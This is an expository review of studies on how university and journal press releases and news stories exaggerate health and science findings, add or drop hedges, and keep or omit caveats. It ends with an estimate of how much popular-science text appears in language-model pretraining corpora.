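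This study is also observational, so the warning about wine and cancer applies to it too. If a paper has a striking result and a confusing abstract, a press officer and a journalist could misread and exaggerate it in the same way, even if the journalist never saw the release. Sumner and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain most of the association, because the quotations and study details in the stories, among other evidence, indicate that journalists were working from the releases. But their data cannot show how many stories would have been more accurate if the releases had been.

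### Other universities, journals and countries

Three later studies repeated the comparison by hand. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, examined 534 releases from eight journals, including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. Bratton and colleagues (2019) examined releases from the same 20 British universities, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. Schat, Bossema and colleagues studied 129 Dutch university releases from 2015.

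| Study | Source of releases | Releases with exaggerated causal claims | News exaggeration after such a release | News exaggeration after any other release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues (2014) | UK universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Sumner and colleagues (2016) | Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Bratton and colleagues (2019) | UK universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
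| Schat and colleagues | Dutch universities, 2015 | 20% | 92% | 6% |

(The Dutch figures also include exaggerated conclusions that were not causal.)

The link between releases and news is therefore well established for causal claims, at least as an association, but not for advice. In the 2014–15 sample, 49% of stories exaggerated the advice after an exaggerated release and 60% did so after any other, a difference that may be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the problem is how exaggerated advice is defined. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer responsibly adds that readers should not eat too much of it, the release counts as exaggerated because the paper contains no such advice.

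Animal research showed the same link as before, but the share of releases with exaggeration fell from 36% in 2011 to 21%. Some universities had avoided mentioning animals so as not to draw attention to their laboratories, but in 2014 most of them began signing the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, which committed them to mention animals in their releases. The drop is probably due to this change and has little to do with hype.

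The lower rate for journals casts some doubt on scientists' belief that they restrain overenthusiastic press officers, because authors are usually less involved in a journal's releases than in a university's. Sumner and colleagues suggest that universities are under more pressure to compete for attention.

The studies differ on whether exaggerated releases get more coverage. Dutch news media were 1.45 times as likely to cover an exaggerated release as an accurate one, but neither British university sample showed a clear difference. Exaggerated releases may be about more newsworthy research, which could bias these comparisons. An experiment that Bratton and colleagues describe avoids this problem by having trainee journalists choose stories from releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect their choices. The trainees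 mostly said they chose stories for the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

All these studies coded releases by hand, which limited them to a few hundred each. For *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained programs to recognize observational studies and to classify statements as correlational, conditionally causal ("may increase") or directly causal. They applied the programs to 16,431 pairs of papers and releases from 2008 to 2020, comparing the conclusion of each abstract with the headline and first two sentences of the release. In 22% of pairs, the release presented a correlation from the paper as causal. Universities exaggerated about 1.5 times as often as journals, which is close to the ratio in the hand-coded samples.

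The newest of these releases date from October 2020, before press officers could draft them with chatbots, so current rates may be different.

### When the paper is already too strong

These percentages all compare press releases with the papers they describe, but papers often overstate their evidence too. Bratton, Adams and colleagues found in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020) that about 40% of 168 papers with purely correlational evidence contained causal claims. The percentages therefore probably understate how often releases go beyond the evidence.

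Randomized trials assign people to treatments by chance, so a causal claim is usually legitimate, but researchers can still make a treatment look better than it is. For example, they may highlight a subgroup of patients who improved, or treat the lack of a significant difference between two drugs as proof that the drugs work equally well. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) call this "spin", whether or not it is intentional. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, they looked for it in 70 trials and their press releases.

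The conclusions of 40% of the abstracts had spin, as did 47% of the press releases. Releases had spin in 26 of the 28 cases where the abstract did (93%), but in only 7 of the 42 where it didn't (17%). Among the 41 trials that reached the news, 41% of abstracts, 46% of releases and 51% of news stories had spin. Most of the spin was already in the abstracts, and the releases and news stories each added a little.

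Yavchitz and colleagues also had pairs of assessors read either the full paper or the press release and judge whether patients should get the treatment. Assessors considered the treatment beneficial in 54% of trials when they read the papers and 79% when they read the releases. They rated the treatment more favorably from the release than from the paper in 19 of the 70 trials, and 16 of those 19 releases contained spin. Coders agreed only moderately on what counted as spin (average kappa of 0.56), but the assessors' benefit ratings did not depend on those labels.

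Yavchitz and colleagues trace most distortion to the abstract, whereas Sumner and colleagues find a great deal of it in the press release. The two results are compatible because a release can exaggerate the claims of a paper that had already exaggerated its data. Sumner and colleagues use the paper as the baseline, so they exclude any exaggeration already in it. Yavchitz and colleagues count that exaggeration because they judge every text against the trial's results.

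### Hedges and boosters in releases

Claim strength on the seven-level scale depends on the main statement alone. To see how the rest of a release differs from a paper, Petrocelli (2024), in *Between Detachment and Commitment*, counted 13 hedges and 10 boosters in 30 papers and their university press releases, on subjects from biology to marketing. Hedges fell from 0.78% of all words in the papers to 0.60% in the releases, and boosters rose from 0.48% to 0.71%. Petrocelli's counts for individual words give these rates:

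| Uses per 1,000 words | Papers | Press releases |
|---|---|---|
| "May" | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| "Suggest" and "indicate" | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| "Could" | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| "Likely" | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| All 13 hedges | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| "Find" | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| "Can" and "will" | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| The other 7 boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrate" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All 10 boosters | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The rise in boosters depends heavily on the verb "find", which accounts for 68 of the 174 boosters in the releases. "The researchers found that" is firmer than "the results suggest that", but it is an ordinary way to report a result and much weaker than "clearly". Without "find", the booster rate is 3.7 per 1,000 words in the papers and 4.4 in the releases, and a simple test no longer shows a statistically significant difference. The most emphatic boosters were slightly rarer in the releases than in the papers, and "undoubtedly"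 and "definitely" did not appear in the releases at all.

By contrast, the counts probably understate the fall in hedges, because Petrocelli compared releases with whole papers, including the methods sections, where scientists hedge least. One of the examples of "likely", that people "are more likely to share a piece of fake news than real news", is also not a hedge in the usual sense, because it reports a difference in behavior without expressing doubt about it. The halving of "suggest" and "indicate", which tie a claim to its evidence, is more informative, and it matches Varttala's counts for *Scientific American*.

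Petrocelli also compared passages with the same content. In a paper on taste and status, the researchers wrote that high-status people mix expensive and cheap items "partly" to set themselves apart from the middle class, and added that they did not suggest this was the only reason. The press release omits both "partly" and the caveat, but keeps the paper's booster "demonstrate" when describing the effect.

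Counting hedges would miss the change in a second pair. According to a paper on children's diets, higher temperatures "are associated with decreases in overall child diet diversity". In the release, they are "an equal or greater contributor" to malnutrition and poor diets than poverty, bad sanitation and poor education. The press officer turned an association into a cause, but the paper's sentence contained none of the 13 hedges, so none were lost.

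Batchelor and Smith (2026), in *Communicating Science to the Public*, compared the grammar of 2,943 professional press releases with that of 153 scientific reports by university students. The releases had more past-tense verbs, more names and more verbs such as "say", but fewer markers of the writer's stance. Verbs of prediction and necessity, such as "will", "would", "should" and "must", appeared 3.1 times per 1,000 words in the releases and 8.3 times in the student reports. This is weak evidence about hedging. Most of those verbs are not hedges, and the students often used them because an assignment asked for a plan or a recommendation. The reports and releases also covered different research.

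They advise people who want to write in this style to minimize "expressions of authorial stance" and to report facts instead of making arguments. Hedges are expressions of stance, so a student who followed this advice too literally would delete them.

One sample release suggests that hedges can survive in quotations. It describes an experiment on obese mice and stress granules, which are clumps that form inside cells under stress. In the main text, the granules "were actually driving the growth of cancer". A few sentences later, the scientist is quoted as saying that conditions such as obesity increase the number of granules and "may drive" the formation of cancers. The quotation is about cancer more generally, which may justify the extra caution. But a journalist who used only the sentence from the main text would leave out both the "may" and the fact that the experiment was on mice.

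### Fewer overstatements in 2015

The study of 462 releases appeared in December 2014 and attracted wide attention, including among press officers. To see whether their habits changed, Bratton and colleagues compared releases from January to June 2015 with those from the same months of 2014. They used the same 20 universities and the *BMJ*, the journal that had published the study. They removed references to the year so the coders would not know which period a text came from. They also excluded papers that already contained causal claims, which reduced the sample to 98 releases and 322 news stories.

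They also used a stricter definition of overstatement that counted only "can cause" and outright causal claims. Reanalyzing the 2011 releases this way gave a rate of 19% instead of 33%, so a good part of the original exaggeration was shifts between weaker wordings, which readers may barely notice.

Overstatements fell from 28% of releases in 2014 to 13% in 2015. The confidence intervals are wide (16% to 45% and 6% to 25%), and if the two samples were about the same size, the difference is roughly seven releases. Bratton and colleagues do not attribute the drop to their group's earlier paper. Other people were also criticizing health news at the time, press offices may have changed staff, and 2014 may just have been a bad year. That last explanation is plausible, given that the rate was 19% in 2011 and that Yu and colleagues found only a slight decline over the decade.

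In the news, overstatements fell from 30% to 20%, which was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues point out that a smaller drop is what one would expect even if releases do influence news. Suppose journalists overstate 70% of the time after an overstated release and 15% of the time after any other. The expected rates in the news are then

$$0.70 \times 28\% + 0.15 \times 72\% \approx 30\% \quad \text{in 2014 and}$$

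$$0.70 \times 13\% + 0.15 \times 87\% \approx 22\% \quad \text{in 2015.}$$

Halving overstatement in releases would therefore cut it in the news by only about a quarter, because journalists would still add some themselves.

### A randomized trial of press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on 312 press releases that tested whether changing a release changes the news. Nine British press offices, at universities, journals and research funders, sent in their drafts before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups and suggested changes based on its group.

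In one group of press releases, the researchers matched the main claims to the type of study, using cautious wording for observational studies and direct causal wording for experiments. For example, the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Randomised controlled trial of optimal press release wording on health-related news coverage* (2015), changes "Alcohol improves social skills" to "Alcohol may improve social skills". In a second group, they added a statement about whether the study could establish cause and effect, which was a caveat for observational research. A third group got both changes. The control group got an irrelevant change of wording, such as "sparkling water" for "fizzy water". Press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion.

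This design measures claims against the type of study instead of the paper's wording, which avoids the problem of overstated papers. The standard is crude, since a large and repeated observational study with good controls can sometimes support a causal claim, but it is the same for every text. Two coders who did not know which group a release belonged to then examined 2,257 news items.

| Share of news items with | Release assigned to the change | Release not assigned to it | Published release had the feature | Published release lacked it |
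|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

The two columns for assignment preserve the randomization, and the differences between them are small. Only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. The reason is not necessarily that wording has little effect, because the groups hardly differed in the releases that the press offices finally published:

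| What happened to the suggestions | Matching the claim to the evidence | Adding a statement about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Releases assigned to the change | 144 | 159 |
| Draft already had the feature | 55 | 48 |
| Draft had no causal claim to change | 30 | not applicable |
| Press office accepted the suggestion | 35 | 66 |
| Press office did not adopt it | 24 | 45 |

Only 35 of the 144 releases in the first column changed because of the trial. Many releases in the control group were also already cautious. Among published releases about observational studies, the main claim was suitably cautious in 91% of those assigned to the change and 82% of the rest. The press offices may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching, or those that volunteered may have been improving anyway.

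Chance may have contributed to the result for headlines, even though it was statistically significant. The researchers suggested a new headline for 22 releases, and press offices accepted nine. Even if a better headline in the release raised the share of matching news headlines by 28 percentage points, as the last two columns might suggest, nine changes among 144 releases would raise the average by only about two points. The observed difference was four points, and it came entirely from the group that got both changes, where 62% of news headlines matched the evidence. The figure was 49% in the group that got only the change of wording and 52% in the control group.

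The last two columns of the results show much larger differences because they compare what journalists actually received. But press officers decided what each published release contained and it wasn't randomized, so this comparison is observational, like the earlier studies. A press office that writes careful headlines may also promote less dramatic studies, or deal with specialist reporters who would have been careful anyway. Still, it's reasonable to think that journalists who read a release are influenced by it.

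The evidence that press releases influence news coverage is strongest for caveats. About 20% of news items included a caveat about cause and effect when the release had one, and almost none did when it didn't. If careful reporters were the whole explanation, some of them should have added the caveat even when the release left it out. The caveats reached the news even though most were in the body of the release and not in quotations, which journalists often copy.

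More cautious releases did not seem to get less coverage. News media picked up 55% of releases, whether or not the researchers had assigned them to have their claims changed. The confidence interval does not rule out a moderate drop, to about 46%. Releases assigned to include a statement about cause were covered 53% of the time and the others 56%, again not a significant difference. Among releases as published, those that contained such a statement were covered more often than those that did not (66% against 52%). Adams and colleagues had not expected this, and it does not prove that caveats attract journalists, because press officers may be more willing to include one when they already expect a study to make news.

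Caveats survived better in news stories based on the earlier releases from universities and journals. When Sumner and colleagues combined those samples in 2016, they found caveats about causal claims in 46% of stories if the release had one and 10% if it didn't. The results probably differ because Adams and colleagues counted only statements about whether the study could show cause and effect, whereas the earlier coders accepted a wider range of caveats. That would also explain why the earlier coders found so many more caveats in stories whose releases had none. By the stricter measure, when a release included a caveat, about four in five news items left it out.

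## Whether journalists remove hedges or add them

Linguists disagree about whether journalists remove scientists' hedges. Batchelor reviews both sides in *Whose stance is it, anyway?* (2024). Adams-Smith argued in 1987 that editors have to present conclusions in definite terms, and Hyland wrote in 2010 that hedges only make a story less newsworthy. Fahnestock's pairs of papers and magazine articles fit the view that journalists remove hedges. But in 2014 Fu and Hyland concluded that popular science writers imitate scientists' cautious style, which makes their articles seem more academic.

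A journalist can also remove and add hedges at once. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, quote three versions of one finding. In the original study, eating more magnesium "is associated with a reduced risk" of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death. Reuters reported that the findings "suggest" that eating more magnesium-rich foods "may have health benefits". Reuters added two hedges, but it also turned an association into a possible effect and replaced four outcomes with one vague phrase. On Twitter, somebody shortened the finding to "#Magnesium saves lives".

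### Matching 6,586 findings

Pei and Jurgens compared news stories with abstracts on a scale too large to do by hand. They started with 128,942 pairs, each a paper and a news story about it, with the stories drawn from 273 American outlets. They found scientific claims in the news by searching for phrases such as "found that", "suggests that" and "concluded that", and kept only the clause that followed. From the abstracts, they took whole sentences that a program had labeled as results or conclusions.

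They then paired a news finding with an abstract finding if the two shared at least three words, ignoring very common words such as "the", and if the shared words made up more than 30% of all the different words in the two sentences. This produced 6,586 pairs. In a check of 70 pairs, 63 were about the same finding.

They scored the findings with a language model they had trained on human ratings of certainty, because hedge counts had correlated only moderately with those ratings (0.55). The version of the model they used correlated at 0.70.

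On the six-point scale, the news versions scored 0.03 points lower than the abstracts, after adjustment for research field, journal, sentence length and several other factors. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. Journalists would produce the same difference if they made one firm statement in a hundred very doubtful (three points lower) and left the other 99 unchanged. UMSI's report that journalists "tend to temper" scientific claims is therefore a generous reading. The result is better evidence that journalists don't usually make findings sound much more certain than the abstracts do.

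Pei and Jurgens also trained a model to recognize what a sentence is certain or uncertain about. They distinguished six aspects:

| Aspect | Example of uncertainty | News compared with abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "approximately 250 individuals" | fewer exact numbers, more vague ones |
| Extent | "a moderate increase" | more vague statements |
| Probability | a medicine "could possibly cure cancer" | more doubtful statements |
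| Condition | a cure that works only "if the medicine can be made shelf-stable" | slightly more firm conditions |
| Framing | "We suspect A has effects on B" | fewer statements of the scientists' conviction or doubt |
| Suggestion | "Patients probably need more medicine" | no clear difference in firm suggestions |

They suggest that journalists write "roughly" instead of giving exact figures because many readers find numbers hard to follow. This rounding would make the news sound less certain.

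### What the comparison leaves out

The 6,586 pairs contain at most 6% of the 106,612 findings that Pei and Jurgens extracted from the news. Because they matched findings by shared words, their sample favors journalists who stayed close to the abstract. We expect larger changes from journalists who rewrote it freely. For example, Wright and colleagues found a paper that calls drone delivery "clearly a lower-impact solution" than driving to a shop. The popular version advises people who forgot an ingredient for dinner to have the store send it by drone. Apart from very common words, the two sentences share only "drone" and "store", so a rule that requires three shared words would exclude them.

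Searching for reporting phrases creates a similar problem, because it misses claims stated without one. Fahnestock's magazine writer stated as plain fact that bees break down flesh with an enzyme, without putting "found that" before the claim. Pei and Jurgens could not have found such sentences this way, although they are the clearest examples of lost hedges.

Keeping only the clause after the phrase can also make a journalist seem more or less certain than they were. If a journalist writes "The study suggests that coffee prevents cancer", the model rates only "coffee prevents cancer", without the hedge or the attribution. If the journalist writes "The researchers showed that coffee prevents cancer", the cut removes a booster instead. Sentences from abstracts stay whole, so phrases such as "we conclude that" and "we suspect that" still affect their ratings.

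This undermines the result for framing. Pei and Jurgens write that journalists tend to discard scientists' expressions of uncertainty, perhaps to make the work seem more objective. But in their figures, expressions of doubt were only 0.8 percentage points rarer in the news than in the abstracts, while expressions of conviction were 6.7 points rarer. The cut could explain either difference, because it removes the place where a journalist would normally put such a phrase. It might even explain the main result. If "we conclude that" and similar phrases add half a point to a sentence's rating, their absence from the news clauses would be enough to produce the whole difference of 0.03.

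The examples Pei and Jurgens print show that journalists sometimes add hedges. In one abstract, being bullied "increases the risk" of parasomnias, which are disorders such as sleepwalking, while in the news it "may increase the risk". All 15 news findings in their list contain "may" or "might", and none of the 15 abstract findings do. They call the list a random sample, but it can't be typical, because the average difference would then be far larger than 0.03 points.

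The sentences contradict each other in two of the 15 pairs. One abstract reports "no association" between hip fractures and the long-term use of proton pump inhibitors, a type of heartburn drug. The matched news finding is that long-term use "may increase the risk of hip fracture". The story may describe other research, in which case the match is wrong. If the match is right, the certainty model would probably class the journalist as more cautious than the scientists, even though the claim rose from level 2 to level 5 on the seven-level scale of claim strength.

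### Fewer associations, more possible causes

To see how claim strength changes, Li, Zhang and Yu (2017), in *An NLP Analysis of Exaggerated Claims in Science News*, reanalyzed the claims that Sumner and colleagues had coded by hand for their study of 462 press releases. They merged the seven levels into four and combined press releases with news stories. Their counts give these shares:

| Kind of claim | Papers | Press releases and news |
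|---|---|---|
| No relation | 5% | 5% |
| Correlational or ambiguous ("associated with", "linked to") | 40% | 21% |
| Conditional causal ("may", "could" or "can") | 9% | 22% |
| Causal | 46% | 52% |
| Number of claims | 820 | 905 |

Correlational claims were about half as common in press releases and news as in papers, and conditional causal claims were more than twice as common. The share of plain causal claims rose much less. Many writers therefore seem to have changed "is associated with" to "may cause" or similar wording. A reader would probably rate "may cause" as less certain than "is associated with", even though it makes a stronger claim.

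This could explain why Pei and Jurgens found slightly more caution in the news while researchers who code claim strength find exaggeration. Vague numbers can have the same effect. If a journalist changes "was associated with a 19% lower risk" to "cuts the risk by roughly a fifth", the number is less precise, but the sentence now claims causation. The two samples are quite different, though. Li and colleagues studied only health claims from the releases of 20 British universities, so we can't be sure that American journalists made the same substitution.

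Li and colleagues also searched the claims from 300 of the releases for hedge words, using a list compiled from biomedical abstracts. They found at least one hedge word in 76% of the claims in papers and 69% of those in press releases and news. This difference understates the loss, because nearly every conditional causal claim contains a hedge, and these claims made up a larger share of those in press releases and news. If the press releases and news had contained the same mix of claims as the papers, only about 67% of their claims would have included a hedge word.

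Among plain causal claims, the share with a hedge word fell from 71% in papers to 58% in press releases and news. A plain causal claim can contain a hedge because the list of hedge words includes "suggest" and "indicate that", as in "our results suggest that the drug reduces pain". Varttala and Petrocelli also found that such verbs, which tie a claim to its evidence, are rarer outside research papers.

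Li and colleagues then trained programs to assign claims to the four categories from their wording. They measured success with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed claims and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect program. The best programs scored 0.72 on papers and 0.61 on press releases and news. They recognized conditional causal claims well, since these usually contain "may", "could" or "can". They most often confused correlational claims with plain causal ones, the distinction that matters most for exaggeration.

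People can also find it hard to tell correlational claims from causal ones. Two graduate students judged about 50 claims that a program had misclassified, and scored only 0.44 and 0.63. These claims were unusually hard, so the scores don't measure how well people do in general, but they suggest that poor programming doesn't explain all of the program's errors.

### Which part of the paper

The main claim of a news story may correspond to several sentences in a paper, some bolder than others. Wright and colleagues therefore compared the news with the full text of papers and matched findings by meaning instead of shared words. They had people rate pairs of findings from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (the same information) and trained a model on the ratings. For news, the model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.79. They applied the model to more than a billion possible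 pairs and kept those scoring above 3, which left 1.1 million pairs from 26,784 news stories and 12,147 papers.

They scored these pairs with the certainty model from the earlier study and with a program that sorts claims into four levels, from no stated relation to plainly causal. The news versions tended to be less certain and make weaker claims than the findings in abstracts, but they tended to overstate findings from the sections where scientists discuss a study's limitations.

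The hand-coded studies found exaggeration in a third or more of news stories. The result for abstracts seems to contradict this, possibly because Sumner and colleagues coded only the main claim of each text, whereas Wright and colleagues included every matching sentence. The program Wright and colleagues used gives the lowest score to a sentence that states no relation, so a passing mention of a result can count as a weaker claim even if the story's opening exaggerates.

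Their result for limitations could mean that journalists report the content of these sections without the doubts. Wright and colleagues note that it could also mean scientists write differently in different parts of a paper. There were about 41 pairs for every news story, so the same news sentence could be matched with both a confident sentence from the abstract and a doubtful one from the limitations section. It would then count as an understatement of the first and an exaggeration of the second. A journalist who wrote every sentence with the same moderate confidence would produce this pattern.

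Whether journalists appear to remove hedges or add them depends a good deal on which part of a paper the news is compared with. In the medical papers Varttala studied, for example, abstracts had far fewer hedges than discussion sections, so comparing the news only with abstracts makes journalists look more careful.

Wright and colleagues also found that press releases and science and technology outlets stayed closer to the papers than general news outlets did. This doesn't show who hedges more, because they told their raters that two findings could get the top score even if one was more certain than the other. For example, a finding that began "Our analysis suggests that" got a 5 when paired with a tweet that flatly stated, "Papers with shorter titles get more citations".

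### Quoted scientists

Most of these comparisons treat a news story as entirely the journalist's work, although it often quotes scientists. Pei and Jurgens removed paragraphs with quotations, in case they contained scientists' doubts about their own work. Batchelor studied quotations separately, in 400 articles from eight outlets, including *Science News* and *PsyPost*. Nearly all the people quoted were researchers.

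| Uses per 1,000 words | Quoted researchers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| Boosters | 8.0 | 4.2 |

The researchers hedged somewhat more than the writers and used almost twice as many boosters. In one article, a scientist said that a new tool for mapping trees "certainly will help" people understand dry regions. The writer was more careful, saying that the method "could be applied" elsewhere but that the algorithm would need retraining. Anyone comparing only the paper and the article might blame the writer for the scientist's "certainly". The reverse also happens. In the press release about obese mice, the scientist's quotation had a "may" and the main text did not.

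The difference in boosters may be smaller than it looks. Batchelor attributes it partly to "I think", which many people would take as a hedge. Counting every "think that" as a hedge would lower the booster rates to about 6.4 for researchers and 4.0 for writers. People also express more opinions when they speak than when they write, and many of the quotations probably came from interviews. Batchelor did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

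Writers often attributed claims to other people rather than say how certain they were themselves. They used "according to" nearly nine times per 10,000 words, more than five times as often as any other phrase of its kind. Batchelor thinks this adds credibility and protects the writer if the claim turns out to be wrong. It also means that a story can be full of confident statements that all come from other people.

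### Headlines, posts and repeated shortening

A headline has little room for attribution or caveats. Li and colleagues give four headlines about a 2017 study of whether exercise habits spread through social networks. The press release from MIT's business school was headlined "Turns out exercise is contagious", and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also used "is". Two news outlets were more cautious than the university. *Gulf News* wrote that exercise "can be contagious", and *Medscape* that it "may be".

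Four headlines are too few to show how often this happens. In the trial of press releases by Adams and colleagues, news headlines matched the evidence less often than the stories' main claims did, by six to eight percentage points in every group compared. Pei and Jurgens would have missed all four headlines about exercise, because none contains a phrase such as "found that".

Wright and colleagues matched 182,000 tweets with findings in papers. Tweets from organizations stayed closest to the papers. Verified accounts and those with many followers changed the information more, perhaps because they added comments or simplified the findings for a wide audience. The most widely read versions may therefore be among the least faithful, though we can learn little about certainty from this measure.

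Shortness is part of the problem, but people also often shorten a text that somebody else has already shortened. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) separated the effect of repeated shortening from the effect of length in an experiment with 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Online workers shortened each abstract in five steps, from about 2,000 characters to 64, roughly the length of a headline. At each step, a worker saw only the previous summary. Other workers shortened the original abstract directly to the same lengths.

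Summaries that had passed through several people gave the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than summaries of the same length that had not. The length limit can't explain this difference, and neither can a wish to sell newspapers, because the workers' only instruction about content was to convey the most important information. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether the conclusion was right but did not separately measure how certainly it was stated, so the experiment does not show how many hedges were lost.

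When an intermediate summary was good, the summaries based on it were less distorted than those written directly from the abstract, because its writer had already picked out the essential information. If this also holds outside the experiment, a journalist may write a more accurate story from a careful press release than from the paper itself.

### Which doubts are kept, added and lost

Journalists often keep doubts about the main claim. Pei and Jurgens found that when scientists framed a finding tentatively or were vague about numbers, the news version also tended to be less certain. Wright and colleagues give the example of a paper on dicynodonts, extinct relatives of mammals. According to that paper, the need to escape large predators "may have" driven their increase in size. The journalist kept the "may have", attributed the idea to the researchers and added that "more research will be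 needed".

Journalists also seem to add doubt to recommendations. When an abstract made a firm recommendation, the matched news finding tended to be less certain. This can be consistent with Sumner and colleagues' finding that news stories often exaggerated advice, because their scale ranked how direct the advice was, not how certain it sounded. A journalist who writes that readers "might want to" drink less wine is tentative but still gives more direct advice than a paper that gives none.

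Journalists sometimes make numbers vaguer without making the claim more cautious. One paper reported droughts in 47% of warm, dry years and 16% of cool, dry ones, a ratio of nearly three. A journalist wrote that warm, dry years were "about twice as likely" to bring severe drought. The journalist may have used another figure from the paper, but readers can't tell that from the word "about".

News coverage can also erase differences in certainty between papers. Pei and Jurgens found that abstracts sounded most certain in less prestigious journals, and that their certainty rose with the number of authors. Findings in the news sounded about equally certain regardless of the journal or the number of authors. In the UMSI report, Pei worries that readers can't tell which findings are more trustworthy. Copying the certainty of the abstracts would not solve this, because findings from less prestigious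 journals would then sound the most reliable.

Hedges on negative results may be especially easy to lose. In the claims Li and colleagues searched, 22 of 27 statements of "no relation" in papers had a hedge word, compared with 17 of 29 in press releases and news. These samples are small, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe a prominent case. In 2006, a trial of women aged 50 to 79 found that a diet lower in fat and higher in fruit, vegetables and grains had little effect on certain diseases. As the story spread, writers left out the caveats and the benefits the trial found, and much of the news coverage claimed that food had little to do with health.

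Even when journalists add a hedge, they can leave out the evidence behind a claim or the conditions under which it holds. One abstract on colonoscopies begins "In this microsimulation modeling study", so readers know that the results come from a computer model. The matched news finding has an extra "may" but doesn't mention the model. On average, news findings stated conditions slightly more often than abstracts did, but not necessarily the same ones. In a study of Kenyan runners, the supply of oxygen to the brain stayed stable during a five-kilometer time trial, but not during a test in which the effort steadily increased. The news finding says that the runners can keep it stable, which "may contribute to their success", but leaves out the second test.

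## How much of a model's training text is second-hand science

A language model learns from both papers and accounts of papers, so lost hedges matter more if the accounts outnumber the papers. They may, since the web is full of news and many journals charge for access. The text that developers use for pretraining provides a rough check. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, or corpus. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

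The leading AI companies do not publish what is in their training data. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) studied commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but had to use public collections of text in place of the real training data. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) reports that even developers who let anyone download a model rarely disclose what they trained it on, and describes a trend toward less openness. The figures below come from the few developers who document their data. A company that bought access to newspapers or journals could have a quite different mix.

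### Papers, web pages and encyclopedias

One of the best-documented corpora is the one behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the number of tokens from each source, both in the text the developers collected and in the 5.9 trillion tokens they chose for pretraining:

| Source | Share of collected text | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
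| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Papers from arXiv, a preprint server | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Academic documents make up about 14% of the training text. The share of research papers is probably a little lower, because the developers collected PDFs by following links from academic sites, and not everything they found was a research paper. Papers also contain second-hand science, since scientists describe one another's findings and, as Greenberg showed, sometimes state them with more certainty than the original papers did.

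Web pages are usually the largest part of other recent corpora too. They supply about 80% of the tokens in *OPEN-1B* (2026). In Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and machine-written web text makes up about 49% of the first phase of pretraining and 38% of the second. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that English web pages make up 36.4% of its second phase, while academic and encyclopedic text together make up 6.4%.

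These corpora are not fully independent. The German-English model takes most of its web text from Nvidia's published data, and *Motif 3* (2026) takes about 70% of its whole corpus from Nvidia's data. If Nvidia's choices favor or exclude popular science, they affect the training text of several other models.

News rarely has its own entry in these lists. An exception is *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which describes a small model for classifying and searching text. A news collection supplied 0.8% of the tokens in the model's first training stage, and filtered web pages, which can also include news, supplied 79%. *Common Corpus* (2025) has far more news, with about 370 billion tokens from newspaper-only collections. But these newspapers are out of copyright, so most are too old to report on recent research.

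### News and research among the web pages

To find out what kinds of pages the web portion contains, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, had a large language model label a sample of pages by topic and by format. They then trained smaller models to imitate the labels and applied them to a corpus of 200 billion tokens. They also recorded how the shares changed when they kept only the pages that scored highest on one of two widely used quality filters:

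| Format | Before filtering | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Press releases and other news from organizations | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |

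Before filtering, news and press releases together are 4.6 times as common as academic writing, but most news is about politics, sports and other subjects. Only 4.1% of the corpus is about science and technology, and another 6.5% is about health. If news and press releases covered subjects in the same proportions as the rest of the corpus, those about science or health would make up about 1.3% of the corpus, half the share of academic writing.

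This estimate is crude, because journalists may write more or less about health than other people do, and many health stories don't report research. Still, it suggests that there is no more science news than academic writing, even before developers add papers from other sources. Counting blogs, essays and encyclopedia-style articles in the same way raises the second-hand share to about 4.8%, nearly twice that of academic writing. The true figure is probably lower, because some blog posts about health, such as personal accounts of back pain, don't describe a study.

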